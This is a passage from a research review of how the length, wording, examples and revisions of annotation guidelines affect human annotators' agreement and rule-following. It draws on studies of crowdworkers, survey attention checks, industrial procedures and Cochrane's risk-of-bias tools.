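
Training can recover some of the lost agreement. Yordanova and colleagues report that, in earlier work on the same cooking videos, two annotators needed to label and discuss about six to ten videos before their agreement levelled off.

### Changing the wording

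Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, changed a few words of the instructions but kept their length almost the same. They asked crowdworkers to mark the important words in a text. Researchers use these marked words to check whether a language model is relying on sensible evidence. Three people annotated each of 100 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 100 commonsense questions with their answers.

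Some workers received vague instructions, such as to mark words that "support" the reviewer's sentiment or are "critical for predicting" it. Others received a precise instruction to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the answer. For film reviews, the precise instruction produced the highest agreement. It also led people to mark fewer words, an average of 21% of a review, compared with 29% to 38% under the vague instructions.

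The precise test also made people more selective with the commonsense questions, but it didn't bring the same gain in agreement. Chiang and Lee suggest that these questions were already easier to agree on, because they are shorter and people share more common sense than taste in films. This fits the hate speech result, where the detailed guideline helped with posts chosen because people disagreed about them.

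Chiang and Lee ran the comparison with hand-picked workers because ordinary ones were unreliable. In an earlier round, the instructions warned that any submission with no words marked would be rejected. Among workers who only needed an approval rate above 80% on past tasks, about 17% of submissions for the commonsense questions still had no words marked, compared with 1.7% among workers with approval rates above 95%. Wording has little effect on people who haven't read the instructions, so its effects might well be smaller in an unscreened workforce.

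### Examples and imitation

Chiang and Lee also gave some workers vague instructions plus four worked examples. Workers picked up the general style of the examples, marking 45% of the words in a film review when the examples highlighted whole phrases, compared with 36% when the examples highlighted single words. But the examples didn't raise agreement on which words to mark.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found much stronger imitation among people who wrote questions for reading and reasoning tests. For each of 14 datasets, they identified the most common phrasing among the examples in the instructions. On average, 73% of the examples shared that phrasing, as did about 60% of the questions workers then wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the workers' questions began with "What is the name".

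Some of the overlap may come from the task itself, since questions about how long things take often begin with "how long". Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions from the instructions for two of the datasets, with and without the examples.

| Task | Phrase | Without examples | With examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration of events | "How long" | 38% | 68% |
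| Working out who or what a text refers to | "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

Ten people is a small sample, but the increase is large in both tasks. The number of different phrasings also dropped, from ten to four and from nine to five.

Labelling differs from writing questions because a writer can copy an example and an annotator has to deal with whatever case comes next, but a similar problem could still arise. If every example of hate speech in a guideline contains a slur, annotators may look for slurs and miss a threat written in polite language. They would agree with each other more, since slurs are easy to spot, but their labels would match the definition less. A guideline could avoid this by including hateful posts without slurs and harmless posts that quote one.

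The pictures of surgical instruments did improve accuracy against a reference, so examples can help. They probably help most when annotators have to recognise something that is hard to describe, like a badly lit instrument behind another one. Marking the important words in a review is different, because four marked-up reviews show the preferred style but an annotator still has to guess the principle behind it before applying it to a fifth.

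### Reconciling the results

The table shows what changed in each comparison. The entries for complexity and coverage are judgements, because most of the researchers didn't measure either.

| Comparison | Length | Complexity | Coverage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Röttger and colleagues: short definition to detailed guideline | Up | Up | Up a lot | Kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.78 |
| Ross and colleagues: no definition to short definition | Up slightly | Up slightly | Up slightly | No consistent change |
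| Quint and colleagues: Meta's rules, shortened | Down | Same | Roughly the same | No fall in disagreement |
| Rädsch and colleagues: 168 to 446 words | Up | Up | Up | No clear change in errors |
| Rädsch and colleagues: 446 to 961 words, with pictures | Up | Up slightly | Up slightly | A third fewer severe errors |
| Yordanova and colleagues: seven to 14 labels | Up slightly | Up | Up | Kappa fell by 0.10 and 0.17 |
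| Chiang and Lee: vague to precise wording | Roughly the same | Roughly the same | Up | More agreement on reviews only |

The length of the instructions alone predicts very little about whether results improve. Results improved in two of the four comparisons in which the text grew substantially or gained a definition, and did not change in the other two. They also did not change in the only comparison that cut the text but kept the rules. The findings of Röttger and colleagues, who added rulings that people lacked, therefore don't really conflict with those of Quint and colleagues, who removed words that people apparently didn't need.

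Coverage does better, but it isn't enough by itself. The 446-word instructions covered more situations than the 168-word ones but had no clear benefit. A ruling helps only if annotators can tell which cases it applies to, and the pictures may have made that clear.

These results fit badly with the prediction that the first few rules help most. Projects usually write a definition first, and in both hate-speech experiments a definition alone barely changed agreement. Such a definition mostly restates what people already believe about hate speech, in words each person can interpret differently. The prediction was about rulings on specific disputed cases, and it may still hold for those. Testing it would require adding such rulings a few at a time, which none of these experiments did.

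The evidence that complexity does harm is limited to eight sets of annotations of a brownie video and the inference that, if shortening Meta's rules didn't help, the rules themselves must be the problem. A proper test would vary the number of rules and their wordiness independently. It would also need a group without any guideline, and enough cases where the rules contradict intuition to show who was applying them.

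An experiment on long guidelines would also need longer texts. The longest instructions that Rädsch and colleagues tried would fit on about two pages, which their annotators could read in a few minutes. Someone working from 43 pages on clothing has to decide what to reread and what to trust to memory, and an experiment with two pages can show little about how well people do that.

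## Which rules people read, look up and skip

An annotator working from 43 pages of guidelines on clothing could fail to apply the rule on mirrors because they never read it, forgot it, didn't look it up or thought it was silly, and the label would be the same in each case. Researchers have found ways to detect when people skip instructions, but they have mostly used them on survey respondents and industrial workers rather than annotators.

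### Hidden instructions

One way to test whether people read instructions is to hide an unusual one in the text and see who follows it. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, gave students what looked like an ordinary question about their favourite activities. The paragraph above it told them to ignore the question and show they had read the instructions, for example by writing "I read the instructions" on the page, so anyone who answered the question failed the check.

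| Participants | Number | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students interested in a psychology degree | 336 | 17.5% |
| Other students | 87 | 28.7% |
| Other students, supervised | 57 | 14.0% |
| New York University, first study | 213 | 46% |
| New York University, second study | 144 | 35% |

The instruction was only a paragraph long, so length can't explain these failures. Supervision seems to have helped, as the supervised students failed about half as often as similar students working alone.

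People who failed the check also missed details elsewhere. In the first New York study, participants said what they would pay for a soda from either a "run-down grocery store" or a "fancy resort". Those who passed the check offered about a dollar more at the resort, but among those who failed, the difference was not significant. In the second study, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check first and made people repeat it until they passed. Those who had initially failed then also offered about a dollar more at the resort. The two studies had different participants, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that most people who failed could follow the wording once they had read it.

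People who failed rated their motivation at 5.5 out of 9, and those who passed at 5.6, so asking people how hard they tried didn't help identify who had failed. An annotation project probably shouldn't rely on people's own word that they have read the guideline, either.

People can fail an attention check and still be somewhat attentive, as the participants who failed in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and Wichgers, 2025) clearly were. Excluding all of them removed 40% of the data without changing the experiments' substantive conclusions.

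Some people fail attention checks despite reading carefully. Babakhani, Paas and Dolnicar (2022), in *Do Instructional Manipulation Checks Measure Inattention or Miscomprehension?*, tracked the eye movements of 21 people. All passed a short check and six failed a long one, but some of the six had put more time and effort into it than the others, so they had probably misunderstood it. YouGov's *Attention check placement and formatting* reports higher pass rates when the check came later in a survey and had no line break. Failure rates are therefore more useful for comparing groups that saw the same check than for estimating how many people read instructions in general.

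### Length and reading time

*Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom, 2024) tested the effect of length directly, using a hidden instruction. Rettig and Blom randomly assigned 4,026 members of a German survey panel to one of four versions of a text about Germany leaving the European Union. Each version included an instruction, just before the last sentence, to click on a logo instead of answering the question below.

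| Length of text (words) | Found the instruction | Mean time on the page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58 | 79% | 34 seconds |
| About 120 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| About 180 | 57% | 66 seconds |
| 347 | 41% | 86 seconds |

The longest text was six times as long as the shortest, but people spent only about two and a half times as long on it. People who missed the instruction spent about the same time on the page whichever version they saw, so most of them probably skipped the text entirely or stopped after a few lines, rather than reading three paragraphs and giving up.

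Reading time alone is a rougher test. Rettig and Blom flagged everybody who spent less than 0.3 seconds per word, and this matched the result of the hidden-instruction test for 83% of people. Another 10% read faster than that but found the instruction, and 7% spent long enough but missed it. Timing was more informative for longer texts, where the gap between readers and skippers was wider.

New recruits were more likely to find the instruction than people who had been on the panel for four to six years. If annotators behave similarly, experienced ones may be more likely to miss a new paragraph in a guideline they think they know. Longer texts didn't seem to put off any group more than others.

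This is the closest thing to a measurement of skipping by length, but the task differs a lot from annotation. People can say how they would vote on leaving the European Union without reading anything, whereas an annotator needs the guideline for at least some cases. The longest version was also shorter than a typical page. No study appears to trace rule-skipping across a range of guideline lengths, so nobody knows how much more people skip at 40 pages than at four.

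Click logs of annotators reopening a guideline during their work would help to fill this gap, but they are hard to find. Such records are feasible, since Quint and colleagues collected browsing data on platform rules. A useful log would record which section the annotator opened and which case was on the screen at the time. It would still need careful interpretation, because annotators may open a section without reading it or rely on memory instead of reopening it.

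### Gated instruction

A project can require people to show that they can apply the rules before they start work, rather than checking afterwards who has read them. Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) call this gated instruction in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*. Their crowdworkers read sentences that mentioned a person and a place, and marked whether each sentence stated a relation between them, such as where the person was born or lived. The official guideline allowed only relations that the sentence stated directly. If a sentence said that somebody worked in a city, marking the city as their home was an error, even if they probably lived there.

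The method has three stages:

1. In a tutorial, workers read a definition of each relation and label practice sentences. They get an explanation of every mistake and can't continue until they have corrected it.
2. They then label five test sentences with known answers, again with feedback. Anyone who gets most of them wrong has to leave.
3. During the real work, some batches of 20 sentences include five more test sentences, this time without feedback. Workers have to get at least 80% of the last ten right to stay.

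The researchers chose test sentences that people were likely to get wrong if they hadn't understood the criteria, so anyone relying on default judgement alone was unlikely to pass. A link to the definitions was available throughout.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues took labels that another team had already collected from crowdworkers for the same sentences. That team had also used test questions, two in every set of 15, and had taken the majority vote of five workers. But it had no comparable interactive tutorial. Two members of Liu's team checked a random sample of 200 sentences against the official guideline:

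| Measure | Earlier labels | Gated instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision (share of marked relations that were correct) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Recall (share of true relations that workers marked) | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement was in precision. The tutorial could explain this if it taught people not to mark relations that were merely plausible, since that is the rule that goes against intuition. Better screening could also explain it, by removing careless workers.

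The comparison can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't randomly assign workers to the two methods, and the projects differed in workers and software as well as training. Even so, a fall in wrongly marked relations from a half to about a quarter is large, and the workers earned only 50 cents per batch plus a dollar for finishing ten. A randomised trial with a third group, screened but not trained, would show how much of the gain came from the tutorial.

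Gating also becomes harder as a guideline grows. Liu and colleagues had only a handful of relations to teach, and they recommend breaking complex guidelines into small pieces with a test after each. Doing this for 43 pages of rulings on clothing could take hours of practice before anybody labelled a photograph, and workers could still forget the early rulings.

### Long procedures at work

Industrial workers often have to follow long written procedures, and researchers can check their actions against each step. Park and Jung (2003), in *Comparing the operators' behavior in conducting emergency operating procedures*, studied videos of nuclear plant crews practising emergencies in a simulator. The senior operators carried out 74% of 1,062 steps as written. In about 6% they skipped redundant actions, such as a check they had already made, and in 20% they changed the order.

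The researchers also scored each step for complexity:

| Complexity of the step | Steps observed | Skipped redundant actions | Changed the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 189 | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Second lowest | 583 | 5.7% | 25.2% |
| Second highest | 218 | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| Highest | 72 | 2.8% | 15.3% |

Skipping was most common in the simplest steps, contrary to the simple prediction about complexity. Park and Jung think that operators follow easy steps because there is little to gain by shortening them, and hard ones because shortening them is risky. That fits the total number of deviations, which peaked at the second-lowest level of complexity, but it doesn't fit the pattern of skipping. More likely, operators skipped simple actions because they knew which ones they could safely leave out.

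These figures don't show that complexity is harmless. The study had no separate category for necessary actions that people forgot, which is the error complexity seems most likely to cause. The 1,062 steps also aren't independent observations, because they came from few operators, at most 24 in any row of the table.

In ordinary work, deviation may be more common. For *The realities of procedure deviance*, Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who used procedures at a chemical plant and 13 administrators from the same company. The users estimated that they deviated 31% of the time on average, with individual answers from 0% to 90%. The administrators' average guess was 20%, and the three who relied on internal error reports put it at 5%. Error reports presumably miss most deviations because most don't lead to a reported error.

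The two groups also disagreed about the reasons for deviations. Five of the administrators thought some were unintentional, but no user said so. Users mostly described deliberate changes to tasks they knew well. One inspected the bottom of a railcar and finished everything there before climbing up, instead of following the written order. People can't easily report a step they forgot without noticing, so the interviews probably undercount unintentional deviations.

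How often people did a task seemed to matter more than how long they had been in the job. Twelve of the 26 users said they deviated more on frequent tasks, and 14 said they deviated less on infrequent ones. The correlation between tenure and deviation was 0.25, which wasn't statistically significant in such a small group. Mendoza and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which more experienced workers deviated more. But according to Texas A&M's summary of that research, workers' characteristics weren't the best predictor.

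Evidence on time pressure is weaker. Some administrators blamed quotas and deadlines, and the report *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules* concludes that outside pressures often trigger workarounds, but neither source compares omissions by the same people with and without a deadline. The report also stresses the influence of colleagues. Five of the chemical plant's users described whole teams deviating in the same way. If a group of annotators did this, kappa wouldn't reveal it, because kappa only measures how much they agree with each other.

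Evidence on length is also indirect. AIChE's *Safety Minute*, a bulletin for chemical engineers, summarises a study in which 632 Israeli nurses and doctors rated how detailed their safety procedures were. Having some written procedures was associated with fewer treatment errors than having none, but beyond that point, longer and more detailed procedures were associated with more errors. The study also found that hospitals typically lengthened a procedure after a serious error, so the errors may have led to the longer procedures rather than the reverse.

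### Four causes of skipping

A project that knows only that people miss the mirror rule can't tell what to change:

| Cause | What the annotator did | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never read | Skimmed past the page on reflections | Require practice on the rule before paid work |
| Forgotten | Read the rule in training but no longer thinks of it | Give reminders and further practice cases |
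| Not looked up | Suspects there is a rule but doesn't search for it | Improve the search, or show the rule beside the photograph |
| Knowingly overridden | Remembers the rule and decides against it | Explain the reason for it, change it, or enforce it |

The methods used so far each detect only some of these. Hidden instructions catch people who never read the text and some who misunderstood it. Interviews are good at finding deliberate overrides but often miss forgotten rules. Video shows which step was missing but not why. Ashraf, Jei and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, coded footage from hard-hat cameras worn by workers flushing a column on a simulated oil platform. One worker did two steps in reverse order, opened a valve quickly instead of slowly, and did not appear to empty the bucket at the end. The task still succeeded, and the footage can't show whether the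 worker forgot the bucket or thought it could wait.

Following up individual mistakes is probably the best way to separate all four causes. A project could pick mistakes on cases where the rule contradicts intuition and check the log for whether the annotator had ever opened the relevant page and whether they searched for it on that case. It could then ask them what the rule was and whether they had suspected one existed, before showing them the text and letting them label the case again. Among annotators who state the rule correctly, those who keep the original label overrode the rule, while those who immediately change it more likely failed to think of the rule at the time or were careless.

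This takes a few minutes per mistake and depends partly on honest answers, but a sample of 50 might show which remedy to try first. A tutorial is unlikely to help if most annotators know the rule and think it's wrong.

### Advice on layout

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) collects advice from a workshop of more than 30 annotation managers at Bloomberg, the financial data company. The managers recommend short, simple guidelines for crowdworkers, who are paid per item and may avoid a task with complicated reference material. Contractors and employees can have longer guidelines if the document is searchable and has a linked table of contents. The managers also suggest putting a summary with representative examples beside each item, and telling annotators in writing where to find any change.

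Each suggestion fits one or more of the four causes, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test them. The managers discussed what had worked for them and then rated the importance of each practice in a survey. "Short" is also hard to define. Park and Jung make the same complaint about aviation's advice to split up long checklists, which is of limited use unless we know how long a checklist has to be before people start taking shortcuts.

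Ross and colleagues came closest to testing the summary, but the definition they displayed above every tweet was too vague to be much use. A better test would put specific rulings beside the cases they cover and leave other rulings only in the full guideline. If annotators then missed more of the omitted rulings than they did before they had the summary, the summary would have led them to stop opening the guideline.

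## Comparisons across annotation projects

Many finished annotation projects have guidelines much longer than the two pages that Rädsch and colleagues tested, and many of these projects publish an agreement score. Comparing these scores is an easy way to look for an effect of guideline length or complexity, but projects also differ in their tasks, staff and training, and any of these can change the score.

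### A meta-analysis of agreement

*What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined the results of 96 studies of language annotation. Annotators chose which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, transcribed the stress and intonation of speech, or transcribed its sounds. The studies reported 346 agreement percentages, which averaged 81% and ranged from 13% to 100%.

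Agreement fell as the number of categories rose, both overall and within each kind of task. The paper's text gives a coefficient of −0.28 for the number of categories and −0.09 for the number of annotators, but its results table swaps the two, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.

Training went with higher agreement:

| Training | Mean agreement | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive (for example, two days or more) | 86% | 5 |
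| Light (for example, a day or less) | 75% | 7 |
| None | 70% | 11 |

Only 34.4% of the 96 studies reported whether the annotators were trained, so the numbers of studies being compared are small. Projects that can afford several days of training can probably also afford better guidelines and more careful staff, so training may not account for all 16 points.

Bayerl and Paul could test only the eight factors that enough studies reported, and guideline length wasn't one of them. A correlation between length and agreement would have been hard to interpret anyway. Rehm (2020), in *Observations on Annotations*, describes a common pattern in which simple tasks have concise guidelines and very high agreement, while hard tasks have low agreement. That description is probably right, but it suggests that the difficulty of a task causes both the long guidelines and the disagreement, and shortening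 the guidelines wouldn't make the task easier.

For stress and intonation, all-expert groups and all-novice groups both averaged 87% agreement, but mixed groups averaged only 78%. Bayerl and Paul suggest that experts rely partly on assumptions that aren't in the manual. A project that hired only experts would get high agreement and have no sign that they were relying on these assumptions.

### Agreement and the number of categories

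Some of the fall in agreement with more categories may be simple arithmetic. Suppose each annotator knows the right label 80% of the time and otherwise guesses evenly among all *c* categories. Both know the answer in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8), and then they always agree. In the other 36%, at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/*c*:

agreement = 0.64 + 0.36/c

Agreement is therefore 82% with two categories and 66% with 20, although the annotators are equally skilled.

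Kappa removes this artefact. If all the categories are equally common, it comes to 0.64 however many there are. But annotators with 20 categories rarely guess among all 20. More often they hesitate between two similar ones. If everyone who is unsure picks at random between the right label and the same wrong one, their guesses match half the time however long the list is, and kappa goes up as categories are added:

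| Categories | Agreement, guessing among all | Kappa | Agreement, guessing between two | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82% | 0.64 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.64 | 82% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 66% | 0.64 | 82% | 0.81 |

So percentage agreement can make a long list of categories look worse than it is, and kappa can make it look better.

Bayerl and Paul analysed only percentage agreement, because too few studies reported kappa. They expected the number of categories to have a smaller effect on kappa, or none. But they also argued that part of the effect is real, since categories in a large scheme tend to be more alike.

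Studies of stress and intonation averaged 4.5 categories and 86% agreement, while studies of speech sounds averaged 20.8 categories and 75% agreement. Guesses match less often when there are more categories, but by a rough estimate that alone would have lowered agreement only from 86% to about 83%, assuming guesses were spread evenly across the categories. Something else must account for the other eight points, such as categories that are harder to tell apart or a harder task.

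Brown, Rood and Palmer (2010), in *Number or Nuance*, separated the number of categories from how fine the distinctions are. WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, lists eight senses of the verb "control", including "lessen the intensity of" and "handle and cause to function". The annotation project OntoNotes merged these into two: exercising power over something or limiting it, and verifying something against a standard. Pairs of annotators labelled sentences containing 40 verbs, with different lists of senses to choose from:

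| List of senses | Average number of senses | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine, complete | 14.6 | 59% |
| Fine, restricted | 5.6 | 53% |
| Coarse | 6.2 | 91% |

To restrict the list, Brown and colleagues used only sentences that shared one coarse sense and offered annotators only the fine senses within it. Cutting the list by more than half didn't help, and the six-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Coarse senses did far better than a similar number of fine ones.

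The coarse list had an unfair advantage, though, because OntoNotes had already tested and revised it to get high agreement. The restricted list was also unusual for a short list, since removing the senses that obviously didn't fit left only difficult choices. The experiment shows that annotators can ignore irrelevant options without much trouble. This fits the earlier point that a guideline with 500 rules can be manageable if only one applies to each case.

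Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues (2010), in *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, also found no clear link between the number of senses and agreement. But they studied only ten words, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Projects that revised their rules

Comparing the same project before and after a revision at least keeps the subject the same. *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) describes a project that built such comparisons into its procedure. For each word, two people labelled 50 test sentences. If they agreed on fewer than 90%, a linguist revised the list of senses and tried again. "Drive" had 22 senses in WordNet. OntoNotes merged some of them, and one merged sense covers driving a nail, driving back invaders and driving somebody mad.

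The procedure succeeded by its own standards. Brown and colleagues report that by 2009 the project had covered about 2,000 verbs with at least 87% agreement. Annotators also worked at least three times as fast.

But merging categories cannot lower percentage agreement. Two people who chose the same fine sense still match, and some who chose different ones now match too. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier team that used an algorithm to merge senses until kappa reached 0.8 for each word, without anyone relabelling a sentence. A coarse list is a good choice if the finer distinctions don't matter for the data's purpose, but the higher score doesn't mean that people are applying the rules better. Annotators can also agree on the wrong sense, and Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008), in another paper called *OntoNotes*, used software to look for such cases.

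*LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) had annotators classify superficial criticisms in peer reviews of research papers, such as dismissing a result as "not surprising". The guideline grew over three rounds, each with 50 review excerpts. Afterwards, annotators who hadn't helped develop the guideline repeated all three rounds.

| Round | Guideline | Excerpts | Kappa, original annotators | Kappa, new group |
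| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Existing conference guideline | First 50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Two more categories and longer descriptions | Same 50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | An example added for each category | New 50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

This is better evidence than most projects offer. Agreement rose even though there were more categories, and the new group never attended the discussions, so those can't explain its improvement. With 50 excerpts, the change from round 1 to round 2 could easily be chance. The rise in round 3 is larger, but that round used new excerpts, and both groups would have improved if those were easier. The new group also had more practice by then.

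In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had three students label 156 tweets, in four sets, for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. After the first set, the students had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion. Before the third, the team defined which political subjects counted and gave examples. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.02 in the first set to 0.45 in the third, then fell to 0.31 in the fourth.

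Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the fall to one annotator, whose work got worse in streaks, particularly towards the end of a set. They left this person out of the final project. This doesn't explain the fourth set very well, because this annotator and one of the others had a kappa of 0.75 there, and the third annotator disagreed with both. Those two could have been making the same mistakes, but the set had only 40 tweets, so the fall may have been chance.

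### What else changes between rounds

Annotators get better with practice, whether or not the guideline changes. For *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* (2016), two medical students labelled Chinese patient records in several rounds, and the team added examples to the guideline after each. The overlap between the students' labels was above 0.964, where 1 is perfect, in every round but the first. The paper attributes the low first score to unfamiliarity with the guideline and the software. If so, agreement might have risen nearly as much in the second round without the added examples.

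Teams usually discuss disagreements at the same time as they revise their guidelines. In *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three sets of 50 documents, and Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then 0.88. The team held a discussion and revised the guideline after each set, so the effect of the revisions can't be separated from the effect of the discussions. The research assistants in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) relabelled the same shuffled sample after discussing it, so they could have improved just by remembering what the group had decided about particular cases.

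Staff changes have a similar effect. Pastor and Oostdijk tested several annotators and chose five for the final project, who reached an alpha of 0.52. Some of the improvement over the earlier sets may come from better annotators.

The decision about when to stop also flatters the last round. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends having the same experts label again after each revision until agreement is satisfactory, with a kappa of at least 0.8 as the usual minimum. Scores on small samples vary by luck, and a project that stops at the first good one will sometimes stop at a lucky one. Suppose two annotators would agree on 86% of all sentences containing some verb. They would still reach 90% on a 50-sentence test about 28% of the time. Given two tries, they would pass at least once about 48% of the time, even if the revision in between did nothing. (The 87%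 for OntoNotes verbs is safer, because it comes from the full annotation and not from the tests.)

Published agreement scores seem to reflect the targets researchers aim for. Bayerl and Paul found mean agreement of 86% for data meant to support automatic annotation, where 80% is the usual minimum, and 74% for studies of reliability itself. They suggest this is because researchers work on agreement until it meets the standard in their field.

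A fairer test of a revision would randomly assign new annotators the old or the new guideline and have both groups label the same unseen cases over the same few days. That costs more than remeasuring the existing team, and the team mostly wants to continue labelling.

### Drift over time

Labelling can also get worse after training ends. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label while three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, classified tweets by sentiment. Kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over seven batches of about 500 tweets, with the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches.

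Abdulmumin and colleagues report no change to the guideline during this time. If they had introduced a longer guideline after the fourth batch, a before-and-after comparison would have made it look like the cause of an 18-point fall.

Pairs of annotators disagreed 1,448 times about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, compared with 420 times about whether it was positive or neutral. Under the guideline, a factual statement about a bad event is neutral and an explicit judgement is negative, so a missing rule can't fully explain the disagreements between negative and neutral. The annotators may have stopped applying the rule, or it may not settle how to label the indirect and ironic remarks that Abdulmumin and colleagues describe as common in Setswana political commentary.

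The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last person's label on the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that annotators should label the same tweets at around the same time. That advice is easy to follow, but these figures don't show that it would work. The long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the annotators had deadlines and exams and may have been paying less attention anyway. Two of them also gave increasingly long runs of the same label. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would be a better test.

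The 0.98 is also suspiciously high. Three people labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they were probably working through the list together. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked. If they did, the early scores were inflated, and some of the decline came from the annotators starting to work independently.

Their version of kappa also raises the scores. It calculates chance agreement from the five available labels, although annotators rarely used two of them. If chance agreement were based on how often they used each label, the overall kappa would be roughly 0.69 instead of 0.76.

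### What projects report

Most published datasets come with too little information to check for any of this. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. About 300 of the projects used human annotators, and these papers reported the following:

| Practice | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
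| Measured agreement | 52% |
| Worked in repeated rounds of labelling and improvement | 22% |
| Ran a pilot study | 22% |
| Trained annotators | 18% |
| Estimated the share of wrong labels | 18% |
| Refined the guideline or categories | 10% |

Klie and colleagues rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers. Some projects surely did more than they wrote down. On the other hand, the sample came from leading conferences and leaned towards popular datasets, so less prominent ones may well be worse. The survey has a weakness of its own, which is that one researcher labelled all the papers and so there is no agreement score for its categories. (The same person did go through the papers again to make the labels consistent.)

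Reported error rates can also be badly wrong. The creators of TACRED, a dataset of relations between things mentioned in a text, checked 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but another team later checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this example to argue for larger samples, but a random sample of 300 should be accurate to within about five percentage points, so sample size can't explain a gap of 17 points. More likely, the creators accepted many labels that the second team rejected, which means the two teams disagreed about how to apply the rules.

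## Risk-of-bias rating in medical reviews before and after its rules changed

Medical researchers have rewritten the guideline for rating a clinical trial's risk of bias several times since 2008, making it first more detailed and then simpler. Over that time, several teams have measured how well raters agreed. Risk of bias is the risk that flaws in a trial's methods pushed its result away from the truth, and reviewers judge it for each trial of a treatment before combining the trials. For example, if patients on a new antidepressant stop coming to appointments when they feel worse, the researchers will mostly measure patients who improved, and the drug will look better than it is.

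### From broad judgements to 22 questions

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, introduced its first risk-of-bias tool in 2008. Raters judged the risk as low, high or unclear for each of several kinds of bias. The first version had simple yes-or-no questions to guide them, but Cochrane removed the questions in 2011, according to *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Pacheco and Riera, 2025).

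Separate teams using this tool rated the same trials very differently. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane's ratings of 109 physiotherapy trials with those of outside reviewers and found a kappa of 0.02 for the overall rating. Agreement was highest on how the trial generated its random sequence (0.62), which is largely factual, and lowest on the catch-all category "other bias" (−0.04).

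Cochrane's second tool, RoB 2, replaced the broad judgements with narrower questions. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, describe five domains of bias, each with a set of "signalling questions" that are meant to be reasonably factual. There are 22 of them in the usual version, though a rater can skip some depending on earlier answers. For missing data, the questions run roughly as follows:

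1. Did the trial have data for all, or nearly all, participants?
2. If not, is there evidence that the missing data didn't bias the result?
3. If there isn't, could the data be missing because of how the patients were doing?
4. If so, is it likely that they were?

A yes to either of the first two questions leads to low risk. In the antidepressant trial, a rater would probably reach the fourth question and answer yes, which leads to high risk. An algorithm turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each domain, although raters can override it. The overall rating is generally that of the worst-rated domain.

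Raters also have to repeat much of this for each result, because a trial might have complete data on deaths but not on quality of life. Sterne and colleagues expected the added structure to make rating easier and raters more consistent.

### Agreement under RoB 2

The first results were disappointing. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters independently assessed one outcome from each of 70 trials, taking an average of 28 minutes per outcome.

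| What the raters judged | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Overall risk of bias | 0.16 |
| Randomisation | 0.45 |
| Departures from the intended treatment, where the trial measured the effect of being assigned to it | 0.04 |
| Departures from the intended treatment, where the trial measured the effect of adhering to it | 0.21 |
| Missing data | 0.22 |
| Selective reporting of results | 0.30 |

Overall agreement is low partly because the rules base the overall rating on the worst domain, so a disagreement about one domain can change the overall rating even if the raters agree on the other four.

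These raters had substantial experience of medical reviews, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their results. They reported trouble with new terminology, the wording of the questions and the subject matter of the trials, which covered many unrelated topics. They hadn't practised together before rating. The study is therefore a fair test of the guidance by itself, but it probably understates how well the guidance would work in a well-run review.

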